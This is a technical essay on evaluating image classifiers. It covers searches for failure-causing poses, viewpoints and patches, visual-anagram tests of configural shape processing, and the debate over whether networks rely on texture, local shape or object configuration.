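A sample can easily miss rare failures. If one scene in 100,000 causes an error, there is a 95% chance that 5,000 independent random scenes will include none that do. If the network classifies all 5,000 correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.06% (3/5,000), but can't conclude that it is zero.

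A search can find rarer failures because it concentrates on the scenes that seem most likely to cause them. For the same reason, the share of its images that the network misclassifies measures how well the search works, not how often the network fails. A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that the network is safe, just as a failed adversarial attack doesn't prove that an image is robust. When a search is run on many objects, the share for which it finds a failure is a lower bound on the share that have at least one view the network misclassifies.

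### Random poses of familiar objects

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used both methods on 3D models of vehicles and street objects. The researchers bought about 100 models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, correctly classified 83.23% of renders from ordinary side views, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs, so the 3D models were easy to recognise.

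They then drew poses at random, with any rotation and a wide range of positions and distances. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of the poses. The often-quoted result that networks misclassify 97% of poses therefore comes from random sampling, without any optimisation.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the range of distances sampled. Most correct answers came from poses close to the camera, but the sample included distant poses in which the object was small. People might fail to recognise the object in some of those too, so the figure isn't the share of recognisable images that the network gets wrong.

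In another experiment, Alcorn and colleagues took, for each object, 100 poses that the network classified correctly and changed one setting at a time to 100 random values. The table gives medians across the objects.

| Setting changed | Poses misclassified | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in apparent area |
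| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

These results are harder to attribute to tiny objects, at least for the three rotations, which don't change the object's distance. The results also fit the MAPS finding that camera distance and elevation are among the strongest factors.

### Searching for a pose with a chosen label

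Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a specific wrong label. Their main renderer couldn't supply gradients, so they estimated them by finite differences. This method renders the scene with one setting slightly increased and again with it slightly decreased, then divides the difference in loss by the difference in the setting:

∂loss/∂w ≈ [loss(w + h/2) − loss(w − h/2)] / h

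They described a pose with nine numbers, three for position and a sine and cosine for each of the three angles. Each step therefore needed 18 renders.

The targets were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often for each object. The search reached the median target in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search that concentrated on promising distances. Random search did so well partly because random sampling had already found the target labels. A search with gradients from an early differentiable renderer reached only 32%, but the comparison isn't exact because those gradients were noisy and its renders were lower quality.

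Alcorn and colleagues tested AlexNet and ResNet-50 on random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified a median of 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so its high transfer rate mostly reflects how poorly it did on unusual poses in general. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 in 27.7%.

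Training on misclassified poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. After Alcorn and colleagues added such poses of 30 objects to AlexNet's training images, its median error on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. A tester should therefore keep some 3D models out of training, because testing only on new views of the training objects would greatly overstate the improvement.

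### Searching for viewpoints in reconstructed objects

A purchased 3D model may look different from the real object a tester cares about. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead used neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A NeRF is a small neural network that learns an object's colour and density at each point in space from photographs, and can then render the object from new directions.

Their search looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints. Six numbers describe each viewpoint, three for rotation and three for position, and the method learns a bell-shaped distribution over them. It maximises

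average loss + λ × entropy

The entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Without the entropy term, the distribution shrinks towards a single viewpoint. With ResNet-50 as the target, setting λ to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of the yaw angle from 4.6° to 21.6°.

NeRF rendering is differentiable, but computing gradients for one 400 by 400 image would have needed more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues therefore drew 50 viewpoints per round, measured the loss for each and moved the distribution towards viewpoints with high losses. After 100 rounds, the search had used 5,000 renders per object, as many as MAPS.

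The experiment used 100 synthetic 3D objects, each with a NeRF built from 100 images. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

| Images tested | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random viewpoints | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Viewpoints drawn from the learned distribution | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Centre of the distribution, rendered by the NeRF | 98 | 92 |
| The same viewpoint, with the original 3D model | 91 | 88 |

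The first row is an estimate of how often ResNet-50 fails over the permitted viewpoints, and the last shows that at least 91 of the 100 objects have a viewpoint from which it fails. But the random failure rate is so high that 100 random views would probably have found a failure for most objects too. Here the search adds the location of a region where failures are concentrated.

The random failure rate of 54% is much lower than the 97% that Alcorn and colleagues found, mainly because the ranges differ, although the objects and networks do too. Dong and colleagues chose limits meant to keep the objects recognisable to people. The camera could go all the way round an object but move closer or further away by at most a quarter of its starting distance.

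To test real objects, they photographed eight with a phone, searched the reconstructions for viewpoints that caused misclassification, and filmed each object from around that viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the video frames for seven objects, including a school bus, a keyboard and a pineapple. It misclassified no frames of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues also found far higher accuracy for ball-like objects.

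Dong and colleagues used the viewpoints found against ResNet-50 to make ImageNet-V, a fixed test set of 10,000 images of the 100 synthetic objects. None of the 40 classifiers they tested reached 50% accuracy, although most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views. Transformers did best. The choice of target doesn't explain the whole difference, although searching against a convolutional network could have made the test unfairly hard for other convolutional networks. When Dong and colleagues searched against ViT-B/16 instead, the transformers DeiT and Swin still misclassified fewer of the resulting images (69% and 59%) than the six convolutional networks did (74% to 83%).

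A single bell-shaped distribution can miss separate groups of viewpoints that fool the classifier. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for failing to find diverse viewpoints. Repeating the search from several starting points, as Dong and colleagues suggest, reduces this problem but doesn't prove the remaining viewpoints are safe.

### Passing gradients back to the scene

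Finite differences work for nine settings but become impractical when there are many more. A surface texture with 256 × 256 pixels and three colour channels has 196,608 values, so each step would need 393,216 renders. A differentiable renderer can compute all these gradients together.

The calculation uses the chain rule. For a scene setting s, image I and loss L,

dL/ds = Σ (dL/dIⱼ) × (dIⱼ/ds), summed over all pixel values j

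The first factor is the gradient that PGD uses. The second comes from the renderer and is the rate at which each pixel value changes with the setting. If raising the light power by one unit brightens a pixel by 0.2, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in that pixel, the pixel contributes 0.6 to the gradient for light power.

The renderer also samples points along outlines and shadow edges, and adds their contribution to the derivative. When a white ball shifts slightly in front of a black background, for example, almost every point in the image stays white or stays black, so its derivative is zero, but the moving outline still changes the image.

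Beilharz and Wallis (*MRD*, 2025) used this technique to look for model metamers, which are physically different scenes that produce matching activations in a network. Their search is a scene-based version of the search for excessive invariance, in which different images produce nearly the same logits. In the material experiment, they rendered an object in a target material from four views, then gave it a different starting material. With shape and lighting fixed, the optimiser adjusted only the material until the network's activations resembled those for the target.

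They tried four materials, including brushed metal and a translucent one, with six networks. Their results table lists 20 of the 24 combinations as metamers. To count as a metamer, a scene had to reach at least the similarity obtained in a separate run that matched the target's pixels directly.

This criterion makes the results hard to compare between networks. For the translucent material, a VGG network passed with a similarity of only 0.635 (1 means the activations point in the same direction) because its baseline was 0.600. For brushed metal, ResNet-50 failed with a similarity of 0.976 because its baseline was 0.977. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scored 0.998 or more for every material. Beilharz and Wallis suggest that this network's features suit the task especially well, but they may just respond little to material. Measuring the similarity between clearly different materials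 would help to distinguish these explanations.

The experiment shows that gradients can guide a network-based search over a scene's physical properties. It doesn't show that the networks misclassify anything, and many of the recovered materials looked reasonably close to their targets. A tester looking for errors would replace the matching objective with the classification loss and check that people can still recognise the object.

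Differentiable renderers also limit the scenes a tester can use. *UNDREAM* (2025) notes that Mitsuba, the renderer in Beilharz and Wallis's experiment, and PyTorch3D don't support complex weather or simulation features. Researchers who need these often use Unreal Engine or the driving simulator CARLA, which don't provide gradients. *UNDREAM* proposes a way to combine differentiable rendering with such simulators. When a tester is searching over only a few camera and lighting settings, CMA-ES or finite differences are usually enough, and they work with any renderer.

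### Whether a failure survives a change of view

A failure found from one viewpoint may disappear when the camera moves slightly. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured this for adversarial patches, the printed stickers that make networks misclassify an object. They optimised each patch from a single view, placed it in a 3D reconstruction of a real scene and rendered 2,457 other views. The success rate of attacks that aimed for a specific label was highest near the original view and dropped sharply as the camera turned or moved away. In driving scenes, the drop was often steeper in one direction than the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side.

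Patches optimised without random changes of perspective, rotation and size almost never worked from other views. Adding these changes during optimisation greatly widened the range of views from which they worked, but adding blur and noise alone did not.

To check the reconstructions, Yuan and Zhang printed patches, attached them to seven objects and photographed each object about 300 times. They compared the patches' success rate in the photographs with two predictions, one from the reconstructed scene and one from warping a flat patch and pasting it onto an image. The table gives success rates in per cent for some groups and overall.

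| Distance and viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| All photographs | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

For close, slanted views, the pasted patch predicted frequent success, but the real patch almost never worked. The reconstruction was much more accurate for these views but overestimated success beyond 3 metres. It agreed closely with the photographs overall (46.0% against 45.3%), partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Testers should therefore compare renders with photographs separately for each distance and angle.

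Yuan and Zhang also subtract the failures that occur without the patch, because a difficult view can cause an error on its own. The same precaution applies to any search over scenes. After finding a failure, the tester can sample views around it to measure how far it extends, and compare the result with the network's error rate on ordinary views. A failure that covers 40° of camera movement matters more in practice than one that disappears after 1°.

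### Making object anagrams

Object anagrams are sets of sixteen patches that show one object in one order and a different object in another, so the arrangement changes while the patches stay the same. This is hard to do with rendered scenes, because turning or resizing an object changes both its parts and their arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made these images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Given pure noise and a text description, it can create a new picture by removing a little noise at a time. To make a wolf that turns into an elephant, the method works as follows:

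1. Choose a random rearrangement P of the sixteen patches, and start with an image z of pure noise.
2. Ask the model to predict the noise in z, given a description of a wolf.
3. Rearrange the patches of z and ask for the noise in that version, given a description of an elephant.
4. Put the second prediction's patches back in the original order, so that the two predictions line up, and average them.
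5. Remove some of the predicted noise from z, and repeat from step 2 until the picture is clear.

In symbols, the combined prediction at each step is

ε = ½ [ε(z, wolf) + P⁻¹ ε(Pz, elephant)]

where P⁻¹ reverses the rearrangement. The method works because pure noise remains pure noise when its patches change places, so both versions are suitable inputs for the model. Each step makes the original order look more like a wolf and the other order more like an elephant.

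The formula that Doshi and colleagues print differs in two ways, both apparently slips. It uses the first animal's description in both predictions, which would make both arrangements show the same animal, whereas their text assigns the second prediction to the second animal. It also adds the predictions without halving the sum, which would remove twice as much noise as the model predicted if the two predictions agreed.

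The first pass produces an image 64 pixels wide, and a second pass enlarges it to 256 pixels. Cutting the larger image into a 4×4 grid gives patches 64 pixels wide. All the images are meant to look like simple paintings in black on a grey background, which limits differences in colour and texture between animals.

### The Configural Shape Score

The test has 72 anagram pairs with nine kinds of animal: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. For networks with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Doshi and colleagues take the highest logit among the classes that belong to each animal, then choose the animal with the highest result. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which the network names both animals correctly:

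score = (pairs with both images correct) / (all pairs)

Random guessing would label both images correctly in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the pairs, or about 1.2%. A classifier that ignored the arrangement completely would score 0 because it would give both images in a pair the same label, although up to half its individual answers could be right.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy on ImageNet where they report it.

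| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Convolutional, very small receptive fields | 41.38 | 2.78 |
| BagNet-33 | Convolutional, small receptive fields | 61.28 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | – | 16.67 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | Transformer | 76.35 | 23.61 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | Transformer | 84.1 | 61.11 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and captions | Transformer | 74.96 | 77.78 |

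The ordinary ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have similar architectures and ImageNet accuracy, but their scores differ by 54 percentage points. With 72 pairs, the standard error of either score is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the difference. High accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses configuration.

Each order brings different patches together, so a network might use a shortcut and recognise the animal from small details where patches meet. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 can detect such details because their receptive fields, 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, can cross the boundaries. They got only two, one and four pairs right, respectively, so the boundaries alone don't give these networks enough information.

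People took the same test. They saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and chose from nine animal icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score but don't give its value, and they report that the best networks come close to it.

Differences in training data may account for part of the gap between networks. The test images are paintings, and a network trained only on ImageNet photographs has had less exposure to paintings than one trained on captioned images from the web. SigLIP also classified the images by comparing them with text, while ViT-B/16 used its ImageNet classes. Testing the networks on ordinary generated paintings of the same nine animals would show how much of the gap comes from the style of the images.

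### Where the arrangement enters the network

To find out how DINOv2 uses the arrangement, Doshi and colleagues limited which patches could exchange information through attention. The network divides an image into a 16×16 grid of its own patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch could attend either only to patches within one or two steps or only to patches further away. They applied each limit at different depths in the network.

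Allowing only nearby attention in the middle layers greatly lowered the Configural Shape Score, but allowing only distant attention had little or no effect. The ordinary ViT-B/16, whose score was already low, depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range interactions in the middle layers are essential for a high score.

However, the two limits leave very different numbers of connections. Counting steps up, down and sideways, each patch has at most 13 patches within two steps, including itself, and at least 243 beyond. Allowing only nearby attention therefore removes about 95% of the connections, which could cause some of the damage. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to 13 randomly chosen distant patches. The result for distant attention is easier to interpret, because it shows that the network can do without nearby attention in the affected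 layer.

Convolutional networks have no attention to limit, so a separate experiment compared activations for pairs of images. In a ResNet-50, activations were more similar for two images made of the same patches but showing different animals than for two different images of the same animal, even in the last layers. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer that scored 77.78%, this was true only in the earlier layers. By the end, activations were more similar for images of the same animal, and sharing patches no longer made a difference.

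### Shape bias and configuration

A network can favour shape over texture and still make little use of configuration. Shape bias is the share of cue-conflict images that a network classifies by outline rather than texture. Training on stylised images, which have misleading textures, raises shape bias, and so does adversarial training. Doshi and colleagues found that neither raised the Configural Shape Score much. For adversarially trained networks, shape bias increased with the training budget while the configural score stayed about the same.

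Shape bias measures a network's preference for shape over texture, so it can rise because the network uses texture less, even if it recognises shapes no better. Removing the misleading texture from the background of the cue-conflict images raised the same networks' measured shape bias about as much as stylised training did. Across the 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the configural score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

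The configural score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with other kinds of robustness. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For reliance on the object instead of the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. The networks differ in size, training data and architecture, so these correlations don't show that better use of configuration causes the other improvements.

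### Checking the labels of generated images

The label of a generated image usually comes from the text prompt, whereas the label of a rendered object comes from its 3D model. The generated image may not show what the prompt describes, and a network that classifies it correctly is then counted as wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated images show the wrong object, and a network's predictions differ from the prompts on 300. If the network classifies all 100 mislabelled images correctly, it makes 200 real errors on the other 900, so its error rate on those images is about 22%, rather than the 30% measured across the full set.

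Searching makes this problem worse because it selects the images on which the network and the label disagree. If 20 of 1,000 images have wrong labels and the network makes 20 real errors, half of the 40 disagreements that a search returns will be labelling errors. *NatADiff* uses a diffusion model to generate natural-looking images that a classifier gets wrong. It guides the model towards the boundary between two classes, which can also produce images that people would assign to the other class or find ambiguous.

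People who haven't seen the prompt should therefore label the images before the tester counts any errors. Several people should label each image, with "unclear" as an option, and the tester should decide in advance how many of them must agree. Checking the images with another classifier is quicker, but it tends to remove the ones that are difficult for classifiers. The tester should also report how many images people rejected, and have people label a random sample of the images that the network got right, since a wrong label can hide an error as well as create one.

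## Why accuracy survives coarse shuffling and collapses under fine shuffling

A standard ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy after 3×3 shuffling but only 28% after 6×6 shuffling. Researchers have offered three explanations for results like these:

- The network relies on texture, such as fur or brickwork, which stays recognisable when its pieces move.
- The network relies on local shape, such as a beak or the rim of a wheel. A 75-pixel patch can hold such a part, but a 37-pixel patch often cuts through it.
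- The network makes little use of configuration, so moving whole parts around costs it little accuracy.

These explanations overlap, because a network that makes little use of configuration must rely on other cues, which could be texture, local shape or both. Texture alone explains the survival better than the collapse, since a 37-pixel square of fur still shows the fur's texture. The best-known evidence for texture comes from unshuffled images.

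### A cat with elephant skin

Many researchers used to assume that networks recognise objects by shape. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) supported this view with evidence that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to small shape differences and can account for many human judgements of shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a cue-conflict test to challenge the view that CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer to repaint the objects with the textures, producing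 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and the four networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories.

Geirhos and colleagues left out the images whose shape and texture came from the same category, and scored the rest by

shape bias = (answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape or the texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

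To test whether convolution itself causes the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The team concluded that ordinary ImageNet training produces the texture bias because texture is enough to solve the task.

The networks' bias toward texture was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues made images without style transfer, by filling an object's outline with another object's texture and leaving the background white. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19 on 40 images of the same kind. The network gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class for 23 images and a lower one for 17. It favoured shape for 14 of the 20 man-made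 objects but only three of the 20 animals. For most images, its top answer matched neither the shape nor the texture.

### BagNet, a classifier that ignores order

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how well a network can classify photographs if it cannot relate distant parts of the image. Their network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters. A 1×1 filter combines the channels at a single position, so it does not enlarge the receptive field. The few remaining 3×3 filters give the three versions of BagNet receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

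BagNet computes a score for every class from each small window of the image, then averages the scores over all N windows:

logit of class c = (1/N) × Σ score of class c in window i

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If three windows have "bicycle" scores of 4, 1 and −2, the logit is their average, 1, however they are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that for a classifier that averages window scores, five loose wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of one.

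With 33-pixel windows, BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel windows it reached 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Geirhos and colleagues' comparison scored 92.9%.

BagNet's results therefore show that local evidence is enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary networks may have learned to use more than local evidence, because their receptive fields are wider. The local evidence may also include small shapes as well as texture, since the windows with the highest scores for "flamingo" showed beaks, and those for the fish "tench" showed the fingers of people holding up their catch.

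### What shuffling does to a classifier that ignores order

BagNet ignores the order of its windows, but shuffling an image also cuts through many of them. The formula for regions left whole by a grid gives the following shares, for an image trimmed to 222 pixels so that both grids divide it evenly:

| Window width | Left whole by 3×3 shuffling | Left whole by 6×6 shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 66% |
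| 17 pixels | 71% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 2.5% |

A network that completely ignored the arrangement of features could lose most of its accuracy on a 6×6 grid if it relied on features about 33 pixels wide. If it relied on features 9 pixels wide, most of them would survive the shuffle. The standard ResNet-50's collapse is therefore better evidence about the size of its features than about its use of their arrangement. It also counts against the idea that the network relies mainly on very fine texture.

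The table counts intact windows, but accuracy also depends on the broken windows, whose scores may favor wrong classes. Running the three published BagNets on shuffled images would test this reasoning directly.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNet

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with ordinary networks by masking parts of images. In BagNet, the effects of masking well-separated parts add up. If hiding the front wheel lowers the "bicycle" logit by 2 and hiding the back wheel lowers it by 1, hiding both lowers it by 3. This need not be true of a network whose output depends on how the wheels fit together. It was nearly true of VGG-16 when the masked parts were more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper networks, which suggests that they combine information over larger distances.

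The networks relied on many of the same places in the image. When Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 small squares that BagNet-33 scored highest, about 13% of the image, the average probability ResNet-50 assigned to its original answer fell to 0.29. The best of four standard methods for locating important pixels reduced it only to 0.38, although those methods had access to ResNet-50 itself.

VGG-16 also classified scrambled images well. When a texture-synthesis program rebuilt each photograph to keep the statistics of its local features but not its overall layout, accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. However, practitioners have found that this program doesn't work with ResNets, so the result may not apply to those networks.

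VGG-16 is therefore the network most likely to work much like BagNet. ResNet-50 seems to use spatial arrangement somewhat more, which is consistent with its higher score on object anagrams.

### The case for local shape

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test overstates the role of texture. They make three criticisms of its design:

- The texture in the images is not pure. It also carries colour and pieces of contour, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognised parts of chairs.
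- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so evidence for the texture's class fills a larger area than evidence for the shape's class.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

The weaker bias with filled outlines supports the criticism about the background. Geirhos and colleagues did run a control in which they told ten other people to go by texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. But they saw the same icons, so the control doesn't settle whether the icons mattered.

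Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preference from reliance. Cue-conflict images measure preference, meaning which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. In an ordinary photograph the cues agree, and a network may depend heavily on one it would not follow in a conflict. To measure reliance, they therefore removed one kind of information at a time and recorded how much accuracy fell.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They shuffled patches to suppress shape and applied a bilateral filter to suppress texture. The filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so it smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges, where the colours on the two sides are too different to be averaged. Twenty participants each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". The table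 gives relative accuracy in per cent.

| | 3×3 shuffling | 6×6 shuffling | Texture smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |

Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, and 6×6 shuffling reduced it by almost three quarters. A network that relied mainly on texture should have lost more accuracy to smoothing and less to shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape.

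They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on several photo datasets and tested them with two kinds of information removed at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained.

### Weaknesses of the suppression test

The choice of photographs may have favoured the network. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected the images that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and losing some texture may affect these classifications less than uncertain ones. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy after smoothing was only 62%. Finer classes probably explain part of this drop, because telling two dog breeds apart requires more surface detail than telling a dog from a truck. Average relative accuracy was still lower after 6×6 shuffling, at 24%, and shuffling reduced accuracy more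 than smoothing did in 88% of the classes.

Shuffling may also have been the stronger treatment. On scales where the original image scores 1, the smoothed images scored 0.52 for texture and the shuffled images scored 0.18 for shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape could lose more accuracy to shuffling simply because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture.

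Even these scores are hard to compare. The shape score compares edges at the same positions in the two images, so it falls when an edge merely moves. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, shifted an image sideways by five pixels, which greatly lowered the score without changing what the image showed. The texture score can't exceed 1, so it can't measure any fine detail that the seams between patches add.

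Shuffling on a 6×6 grid damages both local shape and configuration. The 3×3 result helps to separate the two effects, because 3×3 shuffling already destroys most of the large-scale layout, yet the basic ResNet-50 loses only 17% of its accuracy. The additional loss on the 6×6 grid must come mainly from the extra seams and from breaking up structure that fits in a 75-pixel patch but not in a 37-pixel one. That structure might be the outline of a single part or an arrangement of smaller parts, such as the eyes and muzzle of a dog whose face is 70 pixels wide.

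### Matching the amount of damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the treatments equally strong. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories. Their measure J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is then

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

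For example, if J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They compared treatments that did similar damage by this measure. All five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, kept less accuracy when the treatment suppressed texture than when it suppressed shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

But Jiang and colleagues also changed the methods for suppressing texture and shape. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which softens edges as well as surfaces. In their measurements, a typical blur reduced one shape score to 0.79 and another to 0.57. They suppressed shape by warping the image, which distorts the outline but leaves many small parts connected and recognisable. A network that relied on local shape could well do worse under the blur than under the warping, so the result does not rule out Burgert and colleagues' explanation.

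The damage measure also has problems. Its hand-designed features record where each pattern lies in the image, so bending can count as heavy damage even if the object remains easy to recognise. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the measure, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 images on which they calculated the original separation. With so few images, some of that separation may be due to chance and disappear after any change. Their general objection still holds, because a larger loss of accuracy shows greater reliance only if the treatments are equally strong.

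### Improving the cue-conflict test

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. People agreed fairly well on the shapes (0.73) but poorly on the textures (0.29), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Many images therefore lack a texture that people can name reliably.

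The score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises shapes or textures. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Most tests consider only the 16 categories. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

Kim and colleagues built a test that uses separate images for shape and texture, with ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. For each image, the network scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct class among all its answers, so a correct class in second place earns 1/2. The texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture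 preference of 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The 0.49 figure doesn't show that the network uses both cues equally in ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues chose classes with clear shapes or clear textures and tried to make the two sets equally recognisable, and a different choice of classes could change the figure. But the difference between 0.49 and 0.77 shows that the 2018 figure depends on the images used as much as on the network.

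### Where texture ends and local shape begins

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count any image region with uniform statistics as texture, so a crowd of bottles is a texture even though a single bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of parts as shape. A network that recognises the necks of bottles in a crowd would be using texture by the first definition and local shape by the second.

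Burgert and colleagues suggest that the cue-conflict result may have reflected reliance on local shape. If so, the two experiments largely agree, since both are consistent with a network that uses evidence from small regions and gives little weight to the outline of the whole object.

What we call the features still matters for predicting failures. A network that depends on fine surface detail should fail when images are blurred or heavily compressed. A network that depends on the contours of parts should cope better with smooth surfaces but fail when something cuts or hides those parts. A tester can measure these effects without deciding what to call the features.

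### Whether networks use configuration

Baker and colleagues tested networks on black silhouettes, which have almost no surface detail. VGG-19 had the correct class among its top five answers for 20 of 40 silhouettes, and AlexNet for 15. The networks must have been using contours, since nothing else in the silhouettes distinguished one object from another. They did much worse on line drawings of objects, where VGG-19 got two of 40 correct and AlexNet one, although people recognised all of them easily.

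Networks gave answers such as "warplane" and "studio couch" when shown a simplified silhouette of a bear, drawn mostly with straight lines. The overall shape was still a bear's, but the straight edges resembled those of manufactured objects. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed that networks use local pieces of contour but not the overall shape.

One experiment disrupted the overall shape of objects while preserving local features. Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. The opposite test altered the contour locally and kept the overall shape. People had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects correctly. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (Baker and Elder, 2022) later rearranged the parts of animal silhouettes, which again lowered human accuracy but not that of the networks.

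These experiments are the strongest evidence that networks make little use of configuration, because a silhouette has no texture that could survive the rearrangement. They also avoid the square cuts of patch shuffling. Their main limitation is that silhouettes are unlike the photographs the networks were trained on. A network might use configuration in a photograph, where the eyes and legs are visible, but rely on pieces of contour when these are missing.

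Networks can learn to use the arrangement of features when it helps with the task. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) scrambled features instead of cutting up images. They trained a base network with a small receptive field, froze it and passed its features to another network that could relate them across the whole image. To measure how much the features' positions help, they compared a version that kept those positions with one that scrambled them.

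Farahat and colleagues found that convolutional networks can use relations between fairly distant parts of an image, but that the benefit depends on the type of image. Wide receptive fields improved accuracy much more on hand-drawn sketches, which have no surface texture, than on photographs of animals. Within ImageNet, the networks used different strategies for different classes. They learned spatial arrangements only up to an intermediate scale, which is consistent with accuracy falling sharply between 3×3 and 6×6 shuffling.

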